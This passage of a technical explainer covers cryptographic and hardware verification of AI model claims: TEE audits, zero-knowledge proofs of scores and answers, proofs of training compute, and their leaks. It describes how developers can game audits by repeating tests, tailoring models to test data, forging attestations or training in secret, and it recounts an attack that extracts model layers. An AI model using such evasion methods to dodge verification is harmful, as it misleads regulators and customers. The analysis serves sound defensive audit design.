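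A more serious difficulty is that Tern-2, at 144 gigabytes, doesn't fit in the 94 gigabytes of memory on the prototype's GPU. The developer could halve the model to 72 gigabytes by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, but would then have to test and serve that version. PAL*M doesn't yet support training spread over many machines, which a model of Tern-2's size would need. The model trained in the experiment, GPT-2, has only 124 million parameters.

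### What the formal check covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches for attacks on a protocol written as a set of rules. They modelled cases with data in memory and on disk, and with public and private results. Tamarin confirmed that the signing keys stay secret, that the verifier accepts evidence only from the virtual machine originally installed, and that the result comes from the stated operation and inputs.

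These proofs cover the protocol, not the prototype's Python code. They assume that the hardware works as specified and treat the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit. The threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks.

The check of private results may also miss an attack in which someone guesses the result. The protocol publishes a hash of the private result, and tools like Tamarin normally treat a hash as impossible to reverse. But a test score has so few possible values that a reader could hash each possible value and find the match almost at once.

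### Guessing settings and new records

The training evidence has the same weakness, since its definition includes a hash of the training settings and mentions no salt. The method used to change a model is even easier to guess, because the program chooses it from a fixed list.

The multiset hash causes a further problem when a dataset grows. Suppose the developer adds one record to a dataset of n records and shows evidence for both versions. Dividing the new hash by the old one cancels all the earlier records:

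H′ ÷ H = h(dₙ₊₁ ‖ n + 1) mod q.

A reader who knows n can test guesses about the new record without having seen any of the others. An ordinary hash of the whole dataset wouldn't allow this. If the record names one of 2,000 drugs and one of 50 doses, there are 100,000 candidates. The prototype takes about 2.4 milliseconds to hash a record, so even this fairly slow code could test them all in four minutes.

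Salting would prevent both kinds of guessing. For the dataset, the program could multiply the result by the hash of a random value that is new for each version and disclosed only to an auditor. The random value wouldn't need to be part of the training data.

### Repeating an audit until the model passes

Imamura acknowledges that a developer can run many audits and show only the good results, as it can with signed release records.

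Suppose Tern-2 answers 88% of all possible safety questions correctly, so it should fail a test with a pass mark of 90%. On a random set of 500 questions, it has roughly a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 different sets, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Imamura says the verifier should specify the audit in advance, instead of accepting whichever one the developer presents. For Tern-2, the hospital would fix the auditor program, the questions and the scoring rule. If the model picks its words partly at random, the hospital should also fix the random seed. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the test until the model scores well by chance.

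Even then, the developer can try many slightly different versions of the weights. If it knows the test questions, it can train the model to pass. Schnabl and colleagues' secret test makes this harder, but a developer that sees the score after every attempt can still choose the version that scores best.

Logging every attempt would help here too. In their protocol, the enclave publishes an attestation before it receives the model. If the transparency log also kept these early attestations, readers could see how many audits started but produced no result. Some might have crashed, but a hospital that saw 19 unfinished audits and one pass would have good reason to ask about the unfinished ones.

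A developer can select answers in the same way. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish nonces that expire, which limits how long a developer can keep trying for a good answer. They also suggest that verifiers accept only evidence from whole chat sessions, so that they also see the earlier exchanges.

### When someone can forge a hardware report

All of these designs rely on the TEE's signing key. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack in which Chuang and colleagues extracted such keys from current hardware. They needed physical access to a machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. Whoever has a key can forge attestation reports, so a developer could certify a score of 91.4% for weights it had never tested.

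Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the builder and the auditor. A developer that hosts them has a reason to forge certificates, and a dishonest host could steal the developer's code or weights. Imamura suggests cloud companies, which strictly control access to their data centres. But several of the largest also sell their own AI models, so they may not be neutral towards every developer.

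The recommendation covers the builder and auditor, but the server that answers the hospital's queries needs the same protection. If Tern-2's developer runs that server in its own building and has extracted a key, it can get a genuine audit of one model and serve another, with a forged report that contains the audited model's hash. The hospital would have to require neutral hosting for the server too, which is a much bigger demand on a company that has built its own data centres.

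Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several kinds of TEE, so that the verifier can choose which to trust. This makes false results less likely but puts the weights at greater risk, because one broken TEE is enough to leak them. Suppose each of three technologies has an independent 10% chance of being broken. If the hospital requires matching results from all three, the chance that an attacker can forge them all is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that the weights leak from at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

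## Zero-knowledge proofs of test scores and of the model being served

A forged hardware report could undermine every audit in the previous section. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that risk because they don't rely on special hardware, and the hospital can check one on an ordinary computer. However, proving an answer takes far longer than producing it, although the gap has narrowed a lot since 2024.

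### One proof for the score, another for each answer

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage scheme. The developer first proves that weights with a published hash reach a stated score on a test. Later, when a customer receives an answer, the developer proves that it came from weights with the same hash. A *zkSNARK* is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover can send as a single message.

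Let f be the network's architecture, W its weights and H a hash function. The test has questions x₁ to xₙ with correct answers y₁ to yₙ, and the model's answers are a₁ to aₙ.

| | Proof of the score | Proof of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | f, the questions, the correct answers, the hash h and the score | f, the prompt x, the answer y and the hash h |
| Private witness | W and, if the developer wants to hide them, the model's answers | W |
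| What the proof shows | H(W) = h, each aᵢ = f(W, xᵢ), and the stated share of the aᵢ are correct | H(W) = h and y = f(W, x) |

The hospital checks both proofs and compares the two values of h. As in a TEE audit, the hash also has to cover the adapter and any system prompt.

The developer's software turns f into a set of equations and generates two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The proof system that South and colleagues used also needs public parameters that many people generate together. Each contributor adds a secret and then destroys it. Someone who knew all the secrets could forge proofs, so at least one contributor has to be honest.

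The simplest way to publish a test result is to bundle the proofs for all the questions with the model's answers. Readers can then calculate other statistics, such as whether the model does worse for one group of patients, but a competitor can also train a copycat model on the answers. South and colleagues suggest an extra proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score. This is easy enough for multiple-choice tests. For written summaries, the proof must include the scoring method, so if another model does the grading, the developer must prove that model's computation too.

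### Turning a network into arithmetic

Proof systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the developer converts the network's fractional values to *fixed-point* numbers by multiplying each one by a scale and rounding the result. Real systems normally use a power of two as the scale, but 1,000 is easier to follow.

Take a neuron with weights 0.3714 and −0.2138 and inputs 1.4 and 2. In fixed point, the weights become 371 and −214 and the inputs 1,400 and 2,000. The neuron adds up the products:

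371 × 1,400 − 214 × 2,000 = 91,400.

Each product includes the scale factor twice, so the result must be divided by 1,000, which gives 91 with a remainder of 400. The fixed-point answer is 0.091, and the exact answer is 0.09236.

Proof systems can check multiplication and addition directly, but not rounding. The prover therefore supplies the rounded result and the remainder as extra private values, and proves two facts:

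91,400 = 1,000 × 91 + 400, and 0 ≤ 400 < 1,000.

Without the second fact, the prover could claim a result of 90 and a remainder of 1,400.

For other steps in a network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the prover uses a *lookup*, which shows that the input and output form a pair in a public table without revealing which pair. To prove that the model chose its highest-scoring token, the prover shows that no other token has a higher score.

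The equations hold modulo a prime, so a dishonest prover could pass off a wrong number as the right one if the two differ by a multiple of that prime. Modulo 101, for example, 120 and 19 are equal. The system therefore has to ensure that no sum grows large enough to wrap around. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a 31-bit prime because it makes proofs faster, but then has to prove limits on the size of every intermediate number.

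### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of the work in a language model consists of very long sums. Systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT check them with the *sumcheck protocol*, in which the verifier doesn't have to add up the terms. The prover treats the terms as values of a polynomial whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Take

h(a, b) = 2a + 3b + 4ab.

Its four values are 0, 2, 3 and 9, so the prover claims a total of 14.

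1. The prover adds up over b only and sends the result, q(a) = 8a + 3. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 3 + 11 = 14.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 5, and computes q(5) = 43.
3. The prover sends h(5, b) = 23b + 10. The verifier checks that the values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to 43, which they do (10 + 33).
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 7. The last formula gives 171, and the verifier checks that h(5, 7) is also 171.

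A prover who claimed a total of 15 would have to send a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so a value of a picked at random from a large enough set of numbers will almost certainly expose the lie.

Each round removes one input, so a sum of 67 million terms takes 26 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs the value of h at one random point, and that value depends on the hidden weights. The prover has already committed to the weights as a polynomial, and now proves that polynomial's value at that point. To avoid exchanging messages, the prover can compute the "random" values by hashing everything it has sent so far.

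The protocol as described leaks a little about the weights, because the prover's messages are combinations of hidden numbers. The usual remedy, explained in *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026), is to add random polynomials that hide these numbers without affecting the checks. Sable leaves out this step. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for open-weight models.

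### What a proof costs

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters. Each token takes one such step, so proving a 100-token answer without parallel machines would have taken more than three days. zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published the same year, produced proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, according to Solberg. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. It also presents a much faster protocol, but each of that protocol's proofs includes some of the model's weights.

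Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, a 2025 system by Qu and colleagues, on a machine with 192 processor cores. It took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens of GPT-2, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds the same machine needed to generate them. Using more than 16 cores barely helped, because the cores had to wait for data from memory. Solberg cites about 22 seconds for zkGPT on the same model, probably with different settings.

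zkComposer speeds this up by splitting the network into parts and proving them at the same time. The prover commits once to the numbers that pass from one part to the next, and uses that commitment in both proofs, so the parts have to fit together. With twelve parts, the time fell to 30.6 seconds, or about 320 times as long as generation. With 256 tokens, splitting the text as well as the layers made proving 6.84 times as fast as with zkGPT. If the machine instead proved twelve parts one after another, the peak memory for 64 tokens fell from 240.5 to 31.9 gigabytes, but the proof took nearly twice as long as with zkGPT. Sanjaya and colleagues tested zkComposer only on GPT-2 and three image networks.

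Two newer systems prove much larger models on a single GPU. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. Solberg puts the cost of proving at 41 to 50 times that of computing the same tokens, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has proved Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion for each token. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second in windows of 1,024 tokens, so a window takes about nine seconds if that rate covers the whole batch.

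| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One inference | 388 s | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 64 tokens | 147.7 s | 0.11 MB | Yes |
| zkComposer | GPT-2, 124 million | 64 tokens | 30.6 s | 0.27 MB | Yes |
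| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | By default, the token that follows a window | About 9 s per window, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The systems ran on different machines, so their times are better evidence of the trend than of which system is faster. FlashProve's default proof also guarantees less than Sable's, which covers every token of a reply and the rule for when to stop.

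If Tern-2 uses all 72 billion parameters for each token and proving time grows in proportion to the parameters used, proving one window at FlashProve's speed would take roughly 41 seconds. A multiple-choice test needs only one token per question, so proving a 500-question test would take about six hours on one GPU. A developer could afford that once per release, although a TEE audit would be cheaper.

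### Sending the answer first and the proof later

Proving every answer is another matter, because a doctor doesn't want to wait several minutes for a summary. South and colleagues suggest sending the answer at once and the proof later. They also suggest that customers could challenge only some of the answers. Suppose the developer sends 5% of the hospital's prompts to a cheaper model, and the hospital challenges 100 answers at random. If the cheaper model always answers differently, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

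1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A late proof is slightly weaker evidence, as South and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the committed weights can produce the answer, not that they did so at the time. This hardly matters if the model has only one possible answer to each prompt. But many models generate text partly at random, and almost any text is possible with the right random numbers. Sable computes its random numbers from a value the customer supplies, so the developer can't pick them afterwards.

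The developer also has to serve the model using the same arithmetic as in the proof. Ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, and their results can change slightly with the number of requests they process together. Solberg compared the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B with the usual one and found that they chose the same next token in 86.3% of positions. If matches were independent, a 20-token answer from the usual version would match the whole-number version about 5% of the time. An honest developer who tested and served the usual version would therefore fail most challenges.

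Serving the whole-number version avoids the mismatch but may make the model slightly worse. Solberg measured a difference of at most 1.7 percentage points for two Qwen3 models on two standard tests. FlashProve also has a less strict option that checks every token of a stored reply without requiring each to be the model's top choice.

### Checking a private adapter

Proving an adapter's part of the computation is much cheaper than proving the whole model. The most common kind, known as LoRA, leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

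output = Wx + BAx.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. With a rank of 64, A and B together contain only about one million.

Roy, Potash and Villagra designed *ZKLoRA* (2025) for a case where one party has the base model and another has a private adapter. It checks that the adapter fits the base model without revealing the adapter's weights. The check takes one to two seconds per module (each table that has an adapter), so a model with 320 modules would take between 5 and 11 minutes. For Tern-2, the check could show that a customer's adapter fits Alder-72B, but not that the combination passes a safety test.

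Hiding A and B in the proof doesn't protect them if the other party sees the adapter's input and output values. The adapter is linear, so about 8,192 sufficiently different inputs, with their outputs, are enough to solve for the product BA. Each token supplies one input, so a few long documents might be enough. The two parties should therefore limit how many of these intermediate values they exchange, or hide them too.

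### What stays visible

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the witness, but the public statement can reveal quite a lot.

Sanjaya and colleagues assume that everyone knows the architecture, as is normal for these systems. South and colleagues note that their proofs implicitly reveal the general type of network. For Tern-2, disclosing the architecture would come close to revealing the base model, because few public models are likely to have the same number of layers, layer width and vocabulary size as Alder-72B.

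The proof may reveal the model's size even if the developer doesn't announce it. *NanoZK* (2026) makes one proof for each layer and two more for the start and end of the network, so a reader who receives 82 proofs knows that the model has 80 layers. In the sumcheck protocol, the number of rounds shows the size of a sum to the nearest power of two. The developer can add dummy layers to hide the true number of layers, but going from 80 to 128 would increase the computation needed for proving by about 60%. It could also wrap the proofs in an outer proof, which shows only that a valid inner proof exists for some architecture on an approved list. Solberg plans such an outer proof for Sable, mainly to make the proofs smaller, and has built parts of it.

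Published scores also reveal some information about the model, which adds up over time. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ZK-SR117* that a pass or fail result reveals at most one bit. Ten checks a quarter would therefore reveal at most 40 bits a year. Publishing a score to a tenth of a percent reveals up to about ten bits each time. Both amounts are far too small to reconstruct the weights.

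Giving every customer the same commitment links those customers, just as a shared weights hash does. The developer could instead make a separate salted commitment for each customer and prove that it contains the same weights as the audited one. A Pedersen-style commitment suits this better than a plain hash, because proving that two salted hashes were computed from the same 144 gigabytes of weights would take an enormous amount of computation. According to Solberg, FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches. After that, the developer needs a new commitment and must either link it to the old test result or repeat the test.

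### Recovering a layer's width from a model's outputs

A zero-knowledge proof does not limit what customers can learn from the answers they receive from the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes a well-known example.

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. It computes these scores by multiplying a table U by a list of hidden numbers v:

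z = Uv.

If v has 2,048 numbers, every list of scores z is a combination of the same 2,048 columns of U. Even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the lists can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Someone who collects more than 2,048 lists can use standard linear algebra to count those ways, which gives the width of the hidden layer.

Companies' interfaces returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, not the full list of scores. But some let customers raise the score of any token, which could bring that token into the results. By repeating this, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, which were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it.

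OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers informed them. OpenAI, for example, stopped the score adjustment from affecting the probabilities it reported. These changes made the published method much harder to use, but a careless proof could make it easy again. If the public statement includes the full list of scores, as a simple proof of f(W, x) might, the customer gets the exact numbers directly. The developer should keep the scores in the witness and reveal only the chosen token.

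### When a proof doesn't say which model it concerns

Uddin and colleagues wanted banks to be able to prove facts about their credit models to US supervisors. They trained a simple model on real mortgage applications and proved the difference between its approval rates for white and nonwhite applicants. The proof covered 32,768 applications in 32 batches, each taking less than four seconds. The result was within 0.0029 of the true difference on held-out data. The model had only four inputs, so five exact output probabilities would normally be enough to work out all its weights. The experiment shows that the statistic is practical to prove, but provides little evidence about large models.

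Their design calls for a separate commitment to the weights, but they acknowledge that their implementation doesn't have one. The software builds the weights into the equations, so only the verification key connects the proof to a model. A supervisor learns that some weights produced the stated figure, but can't check whether they match a commitment the bank published elsewhere.

The equations for a test score differ from those for a single answer, so the two proofs have different verification keys. Without a shared commitment, the hospital could not tell whether both proofs concern the same weights. South and colleagues avoid this problem by making every proof output the hash of the weights. Uddin and colleagues describe adding a separate commitment as a fairly modest extension.

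### A true proof of a misleading score

A developer that sees the test data before committing to a model can build one that does well on those examples and badly on others. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying private models and found six at least partly vulnerable to this problem. Three of the six are vulnerable if their test data are public, and the papers describing them suggest the data might be. In one experiment, a model was certified as more than 99% accurate but scored under 30% on new examples of the same kind.

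In these cases, the cryptography worked correctly and the model reached the certified score on that test, but the score didn't carry over to new data. The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, though early tests suggested that neural networks have the same weakness. An extra proof about training wouldn't prevent this problem, because the developer can follow the training procedure exactly with data chosen to produce this result. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't reliably detect the problem.

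The remedy is to fix the model before anyone draws the test.

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The auditor then draws new test examples at random from the kind of data the model will meet in use.
3. The developer proves that the committed model reaches the required score on those examples.

If the test examples are chosen after the developer commits to the weights, it can't tailor the weights to those examples. For this to work, the examples also have to be independent of the training data.

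Luck and colleagues calculate how many examples the auditor needs. With n fresh examples, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than δ is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 2 percentage points, this is less than 0.1%. Halving δ to one point takes four times as many examples, or 40,000. With 500 examples, δ is about 8.7 points at the same level of confidence.

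If the hospital wants to be nearly certain that Tern-2's true accuracy is at least 90%, it has to set the pass mark at 92% on a 10,000-question test, and Tern-2's score of 91.4% fails. With 40,000 questions, the pass mark drops to 91%, so the same score passes. At the speed estimated above, proving 40,000 answers would take about 19 days on one GPU or less than five hours on a hundred.

Large tests also make repeated attempts less useful. If the auditor draws new questions each time, a model below 90% has at most a 0.1% chance of passing each attempt, and at most a 2% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. In the previous section's example of 500 questions, the chance over 20 attempts was 88%.

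The test examples also have to be drawn fairly. Uddin and colleagues propose that the bank first commit to its full set of records. A public source of random numbers then determines which records are tested, so neither the bank nor the supervisor can choose them. The supervisor also has to announce the date of the draw in advance, since it could otherwise wait for a selection that suited the bank. The researchers haven't built these parts, and their experiment used a fixed number instead of a public random one.

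For Tern-2, the auditor could use patient notes written after the date of the developer's commitment, so the developer couldn't have trained on them. Each release would need new notes, because the developer sees the old ones during the test. Luck and colleagues warn that reusing them would bring back the original problem. The zero-knowledge proof hides the developer's weights from the hospital, but the developer still needs to read the notes to run the model, so the hospital would have to remove patients' identities first.

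## Proving how a model was trained: a 2026 proposal and zkLLMPoT

A test score describes a finished model, but some release claims are about how the developer made it. The easiest way to support such a claim is usually to show an auditor information the developer would rather keep private.

| Claim | Obvious evidence | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Training stayed below a legal compute threshold | Parameter count and amount of training data | The model's size and part of its architecture |
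| Training used only the declared dataset | The dataset itself | Private text and the developer's choice of sources |
| The model descends from an approved checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | Both sets of weights and the training settings | The base model and the recipe |

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at about 10²⁵ operations, roughly 23 times the 4.3 × 10²³ in Tern-2's record. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that regulators have to rely on developers' own figures because nobody has a technical way to check them.

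### Earlier proofs of single steps

Training consists of many steps. In each step, the program reads a batch of text, runs the network forwards to predict the next tokens, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights. A proof of training has to cover all of this, not just the forward pass.

Sun and Zhang presented *zkDL* (2023) as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. According to Balan and colleagues, it proved one training step of a 10-million-parameter network in under a second. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) needed about 15 minutes per step for an image network of about the same size.

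VeriLoRA extended proofs of training to language models by proving only the training of an adapter. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove on one GPU.

Proving pre-training, the long first phase in which every weight changes, looked impractical by comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined how countries could check each other's large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it for an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would bring an overhead of about 500,000 times, and for the objection that the developer could not keep its architecture confidential.

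### Recording the run and checking random parts

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose avoiding most of that work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. Nobody has built their design yet, but it would work roughly as follows.

1. Before training, the developer publishes

   h = H(H(A) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(W₀)),

   where H is a hash function, A describes the architecture and one complete training step, and R(D) and R(W₀) are the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial weights.
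2. The auditor picks a random seed and publishes a commitment to it.
3. During each step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tables of intermediate values per layer. The developer adds the roots to a public chain in which every entry fixes the one before.
4. A device on the cables between servers hashes the traffic independently.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain and then opens its seed, which determines what to check.
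6. The developer loads the stored weights for the selected steps and repeats the computation. It then proves that the selected values are correct and match both the chain and the traffic.

The order matters because a developer that knew the seed during training could cheat on the parts the auditor wasn't going to check. The developer produces all the other evidence, so without the network device it could invent consistent values for a run that never took place.

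The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine like the one TrustBOM uses. The checking program is public, and the description A is a private input. For each large table, the program recalculates 4,605 random entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

### Genesis proofs, step proofs and ex-ante attestations

The *genesis proof* comes before the main run. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description. Since the auditor picks the examples after the developer publishes h, the developer can't prepare the result in advance. The proof connects the description to a computation that the developer's machines can perform.

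*Step proofs* check parts of the run itself, from a single operation to a full step. Each step starts with the weights the previous step produced, so the record forms a chain from R(W₀) to the root of the finished weights. To show that Tern-2 descends from an approved checkpoint, the developer would use that checkpoint as W₀. Someone would also have to confirm that the last root in the chain and the weights hash in the hospital's evidence refer to the same file.

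An *ex-ante attestation* is a promise the developer makes before training and proves during it. The developer could promise a maximum number of operations, no reinforcement learning, or a limit on the share of training data that a public classifier flags as harmful. It adds a hash of these promises to the formula for h. The proof of the limit on flagged data covers a random sample of the dataset, so it works for broad categories of text but would probably miss one forbidden patient record among a billion documents.

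### Proving a compute limit

To prove a compute limit, every step proof updates a running total:

Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + f(A), with Fₜ ≤ F_max.

The function f uses the private description to calculate the number of operations in a step, so the auditor can check the total without seeing the layers and widths. For Tern-2, F_max could be the legal threshold of 10²⁵.

A developer that wanted to hide extra compute could train a larger model than it described, or train for more steps. If the real weight tables are wider, their Merkle trees have a different shape, so the first check of a weight fails. If the model has extra layers, the values at the last declared layer don't lead to the recorded errors. If the developer runs extra steps, the servers make extra exchanges, which the network device counts.

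The developer could also train on more data than it committed to. If it uses α times the declared amount, checking Q random inputs catches it with probability

1 − α⁻ᵠ (with Q in the exponent).

Two checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that used ten times the declared data, and 49 checks give the same chance if it used 10% more than declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit of compute alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

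The paper's list of ways to cheat leaves out an important one, secret training before the first proof. A developer could spend 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a model and then commit to the result as its "initial" weights. The operation count would start from zero, and every later proof would pass. The appendix does list proving the origin of the initial weights as a later upgrade. For a model trained from scratch, the auditor could supply a random seed for generating W₀, and the developer could prove that it used that seed. For a model built on another one, like Tern-2, the count would need to include the operations spent on the base model.

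The secret training would have to happen on machines without a network device. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task, which they would assign partly to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

### What the cost estimates include

The estimates below are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimate |
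|---|---|
| Extra cost during training | 2 to 10% |
| Storage for the weights at 100 steps | 81 terabytes |
| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 |
| About 10,600 checks, mostly of single operations | $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months |

Most of the training overhead comes from making the computation exactly repeatable. Computers round floating-point numbers after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, but adding 0.004 to 0.004 first gives 1.01. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the developer has to fix the order or its repeated step won't match the record. Earlier systems avoided floating point by proving a fixed-point copy of the model, but that would not show what the GPUs computed during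 training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this overhead on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. It rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for 8,192 tokens. Large runs often also split single operations across the GPUs in a server, and the settings that make this repeatable reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. The estimate of 2 to 10% excludes this slowdown, on the assumption that someone will write better software.

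The comparison with the earlier figure of 500,000 is also less direct than it looks, because most of the new design's savings in work come from checking only a sample of the multiplications. By the paper's totals, proving every multiplication in one step would take about 200,000 times as much work as proving the sample.

Sampling works well against widespread cheating. If 1% of the training steps are wrong and the auditor checks 1,000 steps at random, the chance of missing every bad one is about 0.004%. But if only one step in 100,000 is wrong, the auditor has a 1% chance of finding it. A few altered steps hardly matter for a compute limit, though they might be enough to plant a backdoor. Proving 1,000 full steps would also cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget, so a thorough audit would exceed the proposal's target of single-digit percentage overhead.

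Storage is another constraint. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy for each of a run's 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. If the developer had room for only 100 copies and each step took about a second, the auditor would have less than two minutes to choose which steps to check before the developer started deleting weights. The developer could then keep the weights for the chosen steps while it prepared the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a version with separate checks for each window of steps, but they haven't fully worked out its guarantees.

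Honest developers may also fail some checks because GPUs make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering.

The 36-month estimate depends on solving thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has done for a complete language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of only a million parameters and say failure would mean redesigning the protocol. They still expect the work to be quicker than developing special verification chips, which they think would take six to ten years.

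### Training runs the design doesn't cover

The design covers the pre-training of *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router network picks the experts for each token, so the developer would also have to commit to those choices and prove them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it generated, so the proof would have to cover how the model generated the text and how the developer scored it. The design would not cover Cursor's Composer 2, which is a mixture-of-experts model trained with reinforcement learning.

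The network device monitors only traffic between servers, not what the GPUs inside one server send each other, so part of most large runs can't be independently observed. Runs spread over several data centres also need more work, because different companies may control the cables.

### Guessing the architecture from its hash

Many models share the same basic design, so a competitor might be able to work out the description A from its unsalted hash by guessing. Suppose the competitor lists 10,000 plausible architectures and 10,000 combinations of batch size, optimiser and server layout, which makes 100 million possible descriptions. A machine that tests a million descriptions per second would get through them all in 100 seconds.

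If the developer publishes only h, this attack usually fails, because the competitor would also need the roots of both the dataset and the initial weights, which in effect act as a salt. But the paper's worked example lists the architecture hash separately in the public record, next to those two roots. The auditor sees that hash in either case.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't add a salt to A. The description contains the random seed for training, which would work as a salt if it were long, random and secret. But the design doesn't require this, and engineers often choose memorable seeds such as 42. The paper's privacy argument assumes that the private commitments are hiding, but a plain hash isn't. The developer could easily fix this by adding 128 random bits to the description.

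The root R(W₀) has a similar weakness when the developer starts from a public model, since anyone can compute the roots of public models and look for a match. To hide its base model, Tern-2's developer could salt this root and prove in zero knowledge that it commits to the weights of one of the approved checkpoints.

### What the counter, the traffic and the timing disclose

The running total Fₜ is public, so it can reveal the model's size even when A is secret. Suppose Tern-2's run had 100,000 steps, and each added 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to the total. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, dividing by six gives the number of parameters times the number of tokens in a batch. If the published training settings include a batch size of 10 million tokens, then

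4.3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 72 billion parameters.

The number of layers is even easier to find. The developer publishes six roots per layer at every step, so 480 roots mean 80 layers. Another rule of thumb puts the parameters of a dense language model at about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the layer width. For Tern-2 that gives a width of

√(72 × 10⁹ ÷ (12 × 80)) ≈ 8,660,

which is close to 8,192, a common choice. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can infer the number of layers and the approximate scale, but argue that developers already disclose both under the relevant regulations. That may be true for a regulator, but a competitor wouldn't necessarily have the same information. The developer could hide the total inside the proof and show only that it stays below the limit. It could also combine each step's roots into one.

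The published hashes could let the auditor test guesses about the messages between servers, so the paper's appendix replaces them with keyed hashes and keeps the key from the auditor. But a keyed hash doesn't hide how much data the servers exchange or when. The volume grows with the number of layers, and the number of exchanges shows how many steps the run has taken. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) found a related leak inside chips that run finished models, where the amount of memory traffic over time could reveal a model's structure even when the memory addresses were encrypted.

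The device also sees the messages before hashing them. In a common way of training large models, the servers send each other pieces of the weights. The auditor owns the device in the stronger version of the design, so a dishonest auditor could try to copy the model. Baker and colleagues warn that network devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest simple, open-source designs that both sides inspect, and physical limits on what the devices can send out.

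If the developer publishes the roots live, anyone can see when the run starts and pauses. Anyone who also knows the planned number of steps can estimate when the run will finish, which helps predict the release date. To avoid this, the developer could send the roots only to the auditor and publish a single salted hash of them at the same time each day.

### zkLLMPoT: proving the result of training

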